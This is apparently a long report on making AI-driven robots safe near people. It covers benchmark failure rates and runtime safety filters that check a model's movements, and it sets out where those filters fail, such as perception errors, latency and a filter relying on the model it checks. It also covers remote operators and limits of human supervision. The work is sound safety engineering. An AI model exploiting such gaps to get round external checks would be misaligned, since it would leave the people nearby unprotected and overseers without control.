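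Hansen and Xu report that a newer model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that the earlier Gemini Robotics-ER models did 6% better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on written injury scenarios and 10% better on videos. A customer can't tell from these relative gains how often a model still misses a danger.

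In Google's tests, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume by itself once the area was clear. Resuming is arguably the riskier step, because if the model fails to detect someone, the robot starts moving with that person beside it. In a fenced cell, a person has to confirm that the danger zone is empty before the robot restarts. ER 2 also made timing errors, averaging 0.96 seconds when it had to locate an event in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. That test did not involve detecting people, but someone walking at 1.6 meters per second covers about 1.5 meters in that time.

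Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Taken literally, this rules out many jobs near people, so a company that wants to use the model near people needs protection that does not depend on it.

### Why the models fail

Most VLAs learn by imitation, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, explain. People or planning software produce demonstrations of a task, and training makes the model more likely to output the same movements. For a demonstration with T steps, training minimizes the loss

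L = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l), summed over t = 1 to T

Here aₜ is the demonstrated movement at step t, oₜ is what the sensors have recorded up to that step, l is the instruction, and π is the probability the model assigns to that movement. The formula has no term for force, distance or injury, so a small deviation that pushes the cookie box adds no more to the loss than an equally unlikely deviation through empty air.

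Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward, doesn't prevent unsafe movements if the reward is only for finishing the task. In SafeVLA-Bench, 76.4% and 78.2% of the tabletop runs by two models trained with reinforcement learning were safe, about the same as for the models trained by imitation.

Demonstrations also contain few near-misses. An operator who steers a robot well produces no examples of an arm about to hit a hand, and Chen and colleagues point out that collecting examples of what to avoid can itself be dangerous. The model is therefore trained on few examples of abandoning a task. LIBERO-Safety's own training data has the same gap, because all 19,664 of its demonstrations are free of collisions.

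A standard VLA also outputs a movement for every image, even one unlike anything in its training data. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on a table, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. The benchmark did not measure the model's confidence, so it is unclear whether a confidence score would have given any warning. Li and colleagues write that errors accumulate over a long movement. One bad step can put the arm in an unfamiliar position, where the next step is more likely to be bad too.

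These causes explain collisions better than they explain the knife or the socket. Many VLAs build on vision-language models trained on huge amounts of text and images, which presumably include warnings about forks and sockets. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses or bypasses this knowledge. In their tests, a vision-language model recognized every electrical and fire hazard when they asked it directly. But this was a separate model with 32 billion parameters, so the result is only indirect evidence about what the VLAs had learned.

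### What safety training gains and costs

If training ignores harm, an obvious remedy is to include it. SafeVLA, an early method from 2025, uses constrained reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing a task while trying to keep the total cost of its violations below a set limit. Fan and colleagues note that SafeVLA's costs are defined only for its own simulated environment. A reduction in those costs is therefore hard to compare with results from the 2026 benchmarks, which tested other kinds of safety training:

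| Training | Model and test | Task success | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of safe and unsafe successes (Fan and colleagues) | π0.5, simulator | 99.5% to 98.7% | Safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% |
| Examples of refusing a task (Chen and colleagues) | π0, simulator | 36% before and after | Completed dangerous runs fell from 33% to 4% |
| Examples of refusing a task (Chen and colleagues) | π0, real arm | 46.0% to 47.4% | Completed dangerous runs fell from 39.6% to 0.4% |
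| 500 collision-free demonstrations per task instead of 50 (Cui and colleagues) | π0.5, simulator | 48.9% to 51.3% | Collisions fell from 12.7% to 10.0% |

For the first of these, Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 runs and formed 607 pairs. Both runs in a pair began from the same position and finished the task, but only one was safe. Training then made the safe run more likely relative to the unsafe one. One round of training took 53 minutes on a single high-end processor. Training the model only to imitate randomly chosen safe runs raised the share of safe runs only to 86.0%. This suggests that unsafe examples are useful, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

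Task success fell only slightly on average, but it fell more on some tasks. On the real arm, refusal training lowered the success rate for harmless handovers from 89% to 83%, while success at discarding a cigarette safely rose from 37% to 55%. Safety can also get worse on one task as it improves on another. When Fan and colleagues concentrated imitation training on two troublesome tasks, unsafe successes fell from 15 to 8 in 20 runs of one and rose from 9 to 11 in the other. Before activating an update at a site, even one meant to improve safety, someone should therefore repeat the tests for every task the robot is approved to do.

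The refusal results may overstate the model's safety. Most of the remaining failures in the simulator were in tasks whose harmless and dangerous versions look alike, such as handing something to a baby. The real arm made no dangerous handovers in 100 trials, but by the calculation used for Digit's operating hours, this shows only that the true rate is probably below 3%. The refusal examples also came from the same kinds of scenario as the test, so the results show little about how the model handles dangers that nobody thought to include.

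Models seem to need training on obstacles to avoid collisions. π0.5 collided in 75.7% of LIBERO-Safety runs without any special training, and in 60.3% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. Customers therefore cannot rely on a robot trained only on clear workbenches to avoid a person's hand.

### From the simulator to the customer's site

Most of these results come from simulators, which have known limits. The simulator behind SafeVLA-Bench calculates contact once per step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. Fan and colleagues warn that some of the measured forces are partly a product of the software. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that LIBERO-Safety only approximates friction and soft bodies and can't fully capture hardware delays. Its simulated people are also more predictable than real ones. A moving obstacle in the benchmark follows a line or a circle, whereas a worker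 may suddenly reach for a bracket that is about to fall.

The failure rates in these tests also don't measure how often robots would injure people. Half of HazardArena's simulated runs involve a dangerous instruction, a far higher share than in a real warehouse. Suppose that one real instruction in 10,000 is dangerous and that the robot completes 40% of those. It would complete a dangerous task once in 25,000 instructions, and only some of these tasks would injure anyone. But a fleet of 500 robots that each receive 200 instructions a day would complete four dangerous tasks a day. The benchmark estimates only the share of dangerous instructions that the robot completes, which is 40% in this example. The customer has to find out how often dangerous instructions occur and who is likely to be nearby.

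Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. When Fan and colleagues moderately changed their thresholds, the models' ranking stayed similar (the average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order). However, halving the force limit reduced the correlation for safety to 0.55. The halved limit is close to what would be suitable for contact with a person's chest, so the safest model around furniture may not be the safest around people.

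In a small trial on real hardware, Fan and colleagues found that robots can also complete tasks unsafely outside the simulator. A low-cost arm tried 40 times to put household items into a box and succeeded 26 times. In 4 of the successful runs, the item slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box. In another, a package of butter rotated in the gripper on the way. The arm had no calibrated force sensors, so the trial could not check for excessive contact force, the most common violation in the simulated kitchens.

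*ARC* points out that even ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site. An integrator can still use the benchmarks to decide what to test there. For the bracket arm, the integrator would repeat each approved task many times with real brackets and a dummy in the worker's place, and record violations separately from successes. The dummy would need force sensors, because an observer can't judge the force of a blow that lasts a twentieth of a second.

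## A safety filter between the AI model and the motors

A safety filter is a separate program that checks each movement an AI model proposes before the motors carry it out. It allows movements within set limits and alters or blocks others. The AI model can be large and opaque because the safety argument depends on the filter, which is much simpler and can be checked by engineers.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give such a filter two goals: to keep the system safe, and to stay as close as possible to the main controller's commands. Engineers don't have to verify the filter again each time the controller changes, which would help at customer sites whenever new network weights arrive. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

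They also describe how a filter saved an F-16 student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. His instructor noticed the danger in time but was in another aircraft, so he could only radio the student, ordering him three times to recover. During the third call, the plane's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

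### From switching to gradual correction

Engineers used this design long before robots ran on neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a way to update factory software safely while it runs. The paper describes a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the code had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars. In Simplex, new software can communicate with the rest of the system only through a trusted safety unit, which can take control if the new software misbehaves.

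In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an upside-down pendulum and let the audience rewrite its control program while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. They reported that no bug could make the balancing worse. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

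Sha returned to the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

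A Simplex system switches completely from one controller to the other. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it can switch back once the system is safe and stable. Near a limit, it may switch back and forth repeatedly, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out the motors. An arm working among cups and cartons would also get little done if it switched to its backup whenever it came near one. Recent filters for VLAs therefore use a control barrier function to correct the movement gradually.

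### The barrier condition

A control barrier function turns a safety rule into a speed limit that tightens as the robot approaches danger:

1. Choose a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.
2. Limit how fast h may fall. Checking only that h is still positive isn't enough, because a fast robot can be unable to stop by the time h reaches zero. The rule is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall.
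3. Work out the worst case. If h falls as fast as the rule allows, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. A robot that starts safe and obeys the rule therefore stays safe.
4. Of all the movements that obey the rule, choose the one closest to what the AI model proposed.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 meters from a person. Then h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in meters. If the robot approaches at speed v and the person at speed w, the distance shrinks at v + w, so dh/dt = −(v + w). With α set to 2 per second, the rule becomes

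v ≤ 2(d − 0.5) − w

The AI model asks for 1.0 meter per second toward a person who is really 0.8 meters away:

| Situation | Measured distance | h | Highest permitted speed toward the person | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person stands still | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | Slows to 0.6 m/s |
| The person walks in at 1.6 m/s | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | −1.0 m/s | Backs away at 1.0 m/s |
| The person stands still, but the sensor reads 0.3 m too much | 1.1 m | 0.6 m | 1.2 m/s | Continues at the full 1.0 m/s |

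In the first case, the speed limit keeps falling as the robot gets closer to the person. At 0.6 meters away, the limit is 0.2 meters per second, and the robot never quite reaches 0.5 meters. The task continues slowly, whereas a simple protective stop would have ended it.

This rule is simpler than the separation formula for the bracket arm. It leaves out the reaction time, the braking distance and the allowance for an outstretched arm, so an engineer would have to build these into h or into a larger minimum distance.

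### VLSA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a filter of this kind to an existing VLA without retraining it. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the single most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector looks for the carton in the image and keeps only its most confident match.
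3. Depth measurements turn that part of the image into points in space. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the center and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere, around the cluster. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.
5. At each control step, the filter computes the movement closest to the VLA's proposal that obeys the barrier condition. If the proposal already obeys it, nothing changes.

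The last step takes about a third of a millisecond, less than 2% of the control cycle, so the filter can keep up with a VLA that sends commands 20 times a second.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in a simulator with π0.5, the VLA that did best in LIBERO-Safety. They made two versions of each of 16 tasks, one with household objects as obstacles near the target and one with the obstacles directly in the arm's path. They ran each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs.

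| Movements available to the robot | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7% to 77.9% | 50.9% to 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | 17.1% to 68.9% | 57.8% to 67.5% |

The filter made the robot safer and more successful on average. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which could hide the object the arm was supposed to pick up. But a collision did not end a run, so the robot hit something in some of the tasks it completed.

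The average also includes a loss on the longest tasks. With position and rotation available, success on these tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, while success on the "Goal" tasks rose from 60.0% to 82.8%. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the VLA behaves erratically and may fail to bring the arm back. This could explain the fall, since a longer task gives the arm more chances to reach such positions.

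Even with the filter, about 500 of the 1,600 runs with both kinds of movement (31.1%) had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to the vision steps, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or made it too small. Discarding a fifth of the points removes stray measurements, but it could also remove the handle of a mug. Some collisions were caused by parts of the arm behind the gripper, which the filter doesn't protect.

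They also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, with two tasks and two obstacle arrangements per task. The VLA hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the paper gives no collision rates for these trials.

### Obstacles that move

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, point out that the vision-language models in existing filters are too slow to run at every step. These filters identify the obstacle once, at the start of a run, and then rely on a picture of the scene that may be out of date if the obstacle moves, as a worker's hand does.

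To measure the effect, Park and colleagues built a filter modeled on VLSA. It received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. They compared it with KNOWS, their own filter, which updates the positions of all objects 20 times a second. During each run, the obstacle moved for 1.5 seconds in a straight line and then stopped. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

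| Group of tasks | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Position updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

In three of the four groups, the filter that used a fixed obstacle position was almost useless. Its mathematics still worked, but it steered the robot around a place the obstacle had left. Updating the position helped a great deal, though the robot still hit something in 14% to 34% of runs.

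KNOWS saves time by reading part of the VLA's internal activity, which indicates the object the VLA is reaching for. The filter treats every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If the signal is unclear, the filter errs on the side of safety and treats the target as an obstacle too.

This shortcut makes the filter depend partly on the model it is supposed to check. If the VLA reached for the wrong cup, KNOWS could stop protecting that cup. A filter that worked out the target from the instruction alone would be slower, but the VLA's mistake would not affect it.

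### What the proof covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, provided that the system has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety filter's guarantees fail when the real system differs significantly from the model. Park and colleagues claim less for their own barrier function, which they call "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate".

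Perception errors are the most obvious gap. In the worked example, a sensor that always reads 0.3 meters too much would let the robot cross the 0.5-meter limit after about 0.36 seconds and creep to within 0.2 meters of the person. The filter's calculations would show the rule being obeyed throughout, so nothing would trigger an alarm. An error in the person's speed can be just as serious. If the filter assumed that someone walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second was standing still, the 0.3-meter margin would be gone in about 0.16 seconds.

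The motors may also be unable to do what the filter commands. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. The robot in the second row of the table has a milder version of this problem. If it is already moving at 1.0 meter per second and can brake only as hard as the bracket arm, it needs 0.6 seconds to stop and reach the required speed in reverse, but the person would reach it after about 0.4 seconds.

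The choice of α matters for the same reason. Hu and colleagues use 10 per second in their simulations. In the example with a still person, that value would let the robot keep its full speed until 0.1 meters of margin remained. An arm that needs 0.15 meters to brake would then overshoot the limit by 0.05 meters. A low α makes the robot slow down earlier than it has to, but it leaves weak brakes more distance to stop the arm.

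A safety proof covers only the hazards that someone has encoded. A distance rule, like a speed monitor, does not account for what the gripper is holding unless someone sets a larger margin for dangerous objects. KNOWS also passes commands to open or close the gripper through unchanged, so it would not stop the robot from dropping a casting on someone's foot.

Finally, there may be no safe movement left. Suppose the person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second, a shelf stands 0.6 meters behind the robot, and the same rule applies to both. The robot has to back away from the person at 1.0 meter per second or faster, but it may back toward the shelf at no more than 0.2 meters per second. If it can't move sideways, no speed satisfies both conditions.

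KNOWS commands zero movement in such a case. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, although it does not help someone whose hand the arm has already trapped. Zero movement isn't safe for a walking robot, which could fall over. An engineer could rank the rules in advance, so that the robot would scrape the shelf rather than hit the person.

### Separate guardrails or safety training

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that robots need several separate safety layers outside the AI model. Their reasoning runs as follows:

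1. In homes and other open settings, developers cannot list every hazard in advance.
2. Serious failures are rare, so training data contain few examples of them.
3. A model will therefore sometimes be wrong, however well its developers train it. If its output goes straight to the motors, nothing can stop the mistake.
4. A single filter isn't enough either. A distance rule can't recognize a dangerous way of handing over a knife, and a language model that can recognize it is too slow to prevent a collision.

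One proposal uses two gates. A decision gate checks the plan before the robot starts, and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate checks each movement on its way to the motors, as AEGIS does. Both gates must be impossible to bypass, and neither should share parameters or training goals with the model it checks.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. They would have the gates cooperate. The system would raise the required distance from 0.3 meters to 1.0 meters because of the heat, and the action gate would slow the robot and steer it to a counter farther away. The decision gate would reject the plan or ask a person only if the robot couldn't keep that distance. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might instead freeze the robot with the pan in its grip.

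The opposing view is that developers should train the model not to propose dangerous movements. One piece of evidence for this is that after refusal training, π0 completed almost none of the dangerous tasks on a real arm. A distance filter could not have blocked those tasks, because the dangerous movements were the same as the harmless ones. A model that has learned to keep clear of obstacles would also need fewer corrections, so it would end up in unfamiliar positions less often.

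Kim and colleagues reply that even a well-trained model can fail in a situation unlike its training, and its unsafe commands would then reach the motors unchecked. Hu and colleagues add that methods such as SafeVLA only penalize violations during training, which makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. These arguments for an action gate are persuasive wherever a robot could injure someone, because rare failures still matter in a large fleet and a speed or distance limit is simple enough to enforce from outside the model.

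The argument is weaker for the decision gate. Judging whether a handover is dangerous takes broad knowledge, so the gate will probably be another large AI model. Kim and colleagues admit that such models often share training data and may therefore fail together, which makes the gate more like a second opinion than an independent barrier. Kim and colleagues also support their case with imagined deployments rather than experiments, so they have not shown how much each layer would add.

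Training and a safety filter work best together, because training can make the filter's corrections rarer and the filter limits the damage when training fails. Hu and colleagues suggest adding training data from the unfamiliar positions into which their filter pushes the arm. Kim and colleagues want models to learn not to keep proposing movements that a gate will reject.

### From a research filter to a safety function

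A safety function such as a protective stop needs evidence that it will work when someone depends on it. Barak Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) reviews what a filter still lacks to control an AI model's movements reliably. He calls the task runtime action authorization, which means deciding from the evidence available at that moment whether a proposed movement may go ahead. The system can authorize the movement, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or escalate to a person.

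Or's main concern is the silent failure, in which the robot keeps running normally on a false picture of the world. He gives the example of a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. It travels at 1.2 meters per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 meters per second squared. With a margin of 0.2 meters, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 meters

If the sensors' view is obstructed and they can confirm only 0.8 meters of free space, the system should block the movement, change it or use a fallback. But if the robot's map is out of date and shows the aisle as clear, a check of the instruction will find nothing wrong, and a motor controller that relies on the same map will accept the speed. The system also needs to check whether the map is good enough to act on.

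Or does not cover certification in detail, but his review points to several things that a certifier would probably ask for:

- **A check on the sensor data.** The system should test whether its information is recent and consistent, and become more cautious when it isn't. AEGIS keeps the detector's most confident match, but high confidence is not proof that the match is correct.
- **A deadline.** A block that arrives after the arm has moved is useless, and Li and colleagues warn that even a correct intervention can fail because of delay. KNOWS takes 49.3 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. That figure is an average, so some cycles may well run over. A safety function needs a limit on the worst case.
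- **A tested fallback.** Stopping, switching to a backup controller and calling a person are each safe only under certain conditions, which engineers have to check for each robot and site.
- **A record.** For each decision, the log should show the proposed movement, the sensor data, the active limits, the software versions, the outcome and the time. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether the model, the sensors or the filter was at fault.

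Or also proposes ways to measure a filter's performance. Suppose an AI model proposes 1,000 unsafe movements and the filter intervenes in 990, but 40 of the interventions come too late. It caught 99% of the unsafe movements but prevented only 95%. Testers should also count how often the filter interferes with safe movements, since a filter that blocks everything would score perfectly on the other two measures.

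Most of AEGIS's collisions came from its vision software, so better hardware alone would not meet these requirements. Certifying just the barrier calculation would be much easier, but it would cover only the part that already works well.

For now, a company could use such a filter in addition to a certified protective system. Or likewise says that runtime guardrails should not replace certified control or verified hardware limits. In the bracket installation, the filter would steer the arm around cups and trays, while a laser scanner and a certified speed limit protected the worker. If the filter failed, the arm might break a cup, but the scanner would still stop it before it reached someone walking in.

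### When a filter should call a person

A filter that corrects a movement 20 times a second has to act without waiting for a person, who can take over only after the robot has reached a state it can hold safely. For the arm, this may mean staying still. A robot holding a hot pan should put it down before stopping, if it can.

Small corrections, such as steering around a carton, don't need anyone's attention. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between filters that return control as soon as the danger has passed and "latched" filters, which keep control until a set condition is met. That condition can be that a person has looked into the problem and decided to return control. Latching makes sense when the filter found no safe movement, when sensors gave conflicting positions for a person, or when the model kept outputting a movement that the filter had already blocked. In each case, resuming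 automatically could lead straight back to the same problem.

A person can also help before the robot moves, for instance when an instruction is ambiguous or the object is not on the approved list. Asking then takes only a little time.

If the filter calls a person too often, people may turn it off or stop checking. When the Air Force developed its ground-collision system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The developers therefore measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and designed the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. A warehouse worker who has to clear 50 harmless stops a shift could easily start clearing them without looking.

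The F-16 system has an off switch and a setting with smaller margins, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust it. This argument applies poorly to robots because a pilot who turns off the system mainly risks his own life, while a site manager who turns off a robot's filter, or reduces its minimum distance from 0.5 to 0.3 meters, puts other people at risk. Someone responsible for safety should approve such a change while the robot is stopped.

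## Remote operators and stop buttons: what a person can do while the robot moves

When a safety filter stops a robot and triggers a request for help, the person who responds may be in another city. Employees of the Norwegian-American company 1X can also steer its household humanoid, NEO, through chores that its software can't yet do, seeing the home only on a screen.

### How 1X's operators control NEO

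1X opened orders for its NEO home robot on October 28, 2025. According to Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, the owner gives NEO a list of chores and a time to do them. NEO does familiar chores by itself. For an unfamiliar one, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot, which also helps it learn the chore. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that these experts wear virtual reality headsets and take control during the scheduled periods.

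Remote operators take over the NEO robot only at the owner's request, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The owner can end a task at any time, and NEO's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over. The Robot Report adds that NEO can blur people's faces and stay out of "no go" zones.

Most of these approvals protect privacy by settling who may look into the home and when. They don't settle how close NEO's hand may come to someone. An owner who books an hour of tidying has not decided whether the robot may reach over a sleeping baby. The no-go zones probably do the most for safety, because a robot that never enters the nursery can't hurt anyone there, whoever is steering it. Blurring could slightly reduce safety, since an operator who can't see a face may not notice that the person is looking away.

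1X also limits NEO's tasks. Road to VR reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says the robot can't pick up anything overly heavy, hot or sharp. This excludes knives and hot pans, two of the hardest cases for a robot near people. A human operator can sensibly apply such a rule to objects that aren't on any list, which the AI models tested on hazardous instructions often failed to do.

The limits on force are vaguer. Jang and colleagues credit NEO's safety to gentle, tendon-driven joints, a soft body and a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms), less than half that of the earlier Digit. They don't give a maximum contact force or hand speed, but they write that NEO can lift over 150 pounds (68 kilograms). Holding up that weight takes about 670 newtons, nearly five times ISO's limit of 140 newtons for sustained contact with the chest. NEO presumably needs both arms and its legs for such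 a lift, so a single hand may be much weaker. Still, the figure suggests that softness alone can't keep every contact harmless, so the software also has to limit the force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

In 2026, 1X began full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first NEO robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Børnich had said at the launch that human operators would do much of the work in the beginning (DroneXL, 2025), and Mielnik expected the same of the first US deliveries (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). On October 25, the Russian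 technology magazine Computerra described NEO as on sale but working under an operator in a headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). It is unclear how many households had received one by early December.

### Why nobody can approve each movement

Suppose NEO's hand is moving at 1.0 meter per second when a child steps in front of it. The network takes 0.2 seconds to carry the picture to the operator and the stop command back. The operator takes 1.0 second to understand the picture and press a button, and the hand then brakes evenly to a halt over 0.3 seconds. The table compares this with a person pressing a button in the same room and with an automatic stop that reacts in 0.1 seconds.

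| Who or what stops the hand | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | 1.0 × (0.2 + 1.0) = 1.20 m | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | 1.35 m |
| Person in the room | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 m | 0.15 m | 1.15 m |
| Automatic stop | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |

If the child is within arm's reach of the robot, the hand will reach the child before either person has pressed anything. Even a perfect connection would shorten the stopping distance by only 20 centimeters. Slowing the hand helps much more. At 0.2 meters per second, with equally hard braking, the operator could stop it within about 25 centimeters, about the same distance the automatic stop needs at full speed. The slower speed would suit a robot handing someone a cup, but it would make most chores very slow.

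Asking the operator to approve each movement in advance would also fail, because it would take too long. DroneXL reports that NEO took two minutes to fold a sweater. If NEO's software issued 200 joint targets a second, as Figure's does, the job would involve 24,000 targets. At 1.2 seconds each, approving them would take eight hours. The operator could approve a whole path at once, but the approval would apply only to the scene in the picture, and the child might step into the path a second later.

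An operator steering NEO chooses its movements from images that are slightly out of date, so automatic limits on speed and force should apply to the operator's commands as well as the AI model's. A robot can hurt someone even when it copies a person faithfully. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a humanoid kicked an engineer while imitating human movements in real time.

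NEO and Digit both walk on two legs, so a stop command for NEO, like one from the pendant that managers use to stop Digit, has to end in a stable posture. If the owner ends a task while NEO is carrying a full glass, the robot should put the glass down before it stops.

People can still make several decisions well, because the robot can wait for them. Before NEO starts, the owner can authorize a task and say which objects and rooms it includes. If NEO finds a pill bottle among the toys, it can leave the bottle alone, sit down and ask a remote operator, who then has time to look at the picture and phone the owner if necessary. Such delays do little harm in a home, where chores like laundry can usually wait until evening.

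A person can also approve a restart after the robot stops. This is harder from a distance, since a toddler may be sitting behind the robot, outside the cameras' view. NEO could look all around before asking for approval. If the cameras can't show the whole area, somebody in the room should confirm that it is clear. The automatic stop has to keep working after an approved restart, because a toddler can crawl back, as the worker stepped within reach of the robot in 2018.

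### What experiments show about human supervisors

The one-second reaction time in the calculation assumes that the operator is already watching. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control of a car that was driving itself at 70 miles per hour. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

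The drivers in that experiment faced no emergency and could take as long as they liked. People react faster when they see a crash coming, so the median overstates how long someone would take to press a stop button. It is a better guide for when a robot asks someone to take over its task, because a new operator has to work out what the robot is holding and who is nearby. A robot that needs help should therefore be able to wait half a minute, to allow for operators who are slower than average.

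Supervisors also miss faults, especially when a machine rarely fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers do a simulated flight task in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and had to step in when it missed a problem. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four in five when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both conditions.

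As 1X makes NEO more capable, its operators will see fewer mistakes and may look less carefully for the next one. Having operators do nothing but watch would help, but it would remove most of the savings from automation. 1X could also occasionally insert staged faults into the video to keep operators alert and measure how many faults they miss.

People can keep trusting a robot even after it makes an obvious mistake. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot during the alarm, although half had just seen it navigate badly. They were visitors in an unfamiliar building rather than trained supervisors, and some may have guessed that the fire was staged. The result is more worrying for owners and guests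 than for 1X's operators, because a family that has watched NEO fumble may still trust it around a baby.

Companies will want each operator to look after several robots. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people direct 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots in a search for disaster victims. When participants both steered the robots and watched the robots' cameras for victims, performance improved from 4 robots to 8 but got worse from 8 to 12. With each increase in team size, workload rose and each robot contributed less. These robots searched for people but did not work within reach of them, so the study does not show that one operator can safely supervise eight household robots.

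Robots that share an operator may often need help at the same time. As a rough calculation, suppose each robot needs an operator 10% of the time, at random moments. Ten robots would then keep one operator fully occupied on average. But when one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine also does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. With five robots, it is still 34%. Some robots will have to wait, which is acceptable only if they can wait safely. An operator who is meant to stop dangerous movements can't supervise ten robots this way, because one robot could hit a child while the operator is dealing with another.

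### The kick in Urumqi

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in northwestern China, kicked a boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt, and his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree and reports that the exact cause of the kick was not established.

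The audience was very close to the robot. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* describes a video, shared by NBC News, in which children and adults stand around the robot as it punches, spins and raises its leg. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) that there was no solid barrier. The reports don't give a distance, but the boy was evidently within reach of the robot's leg.

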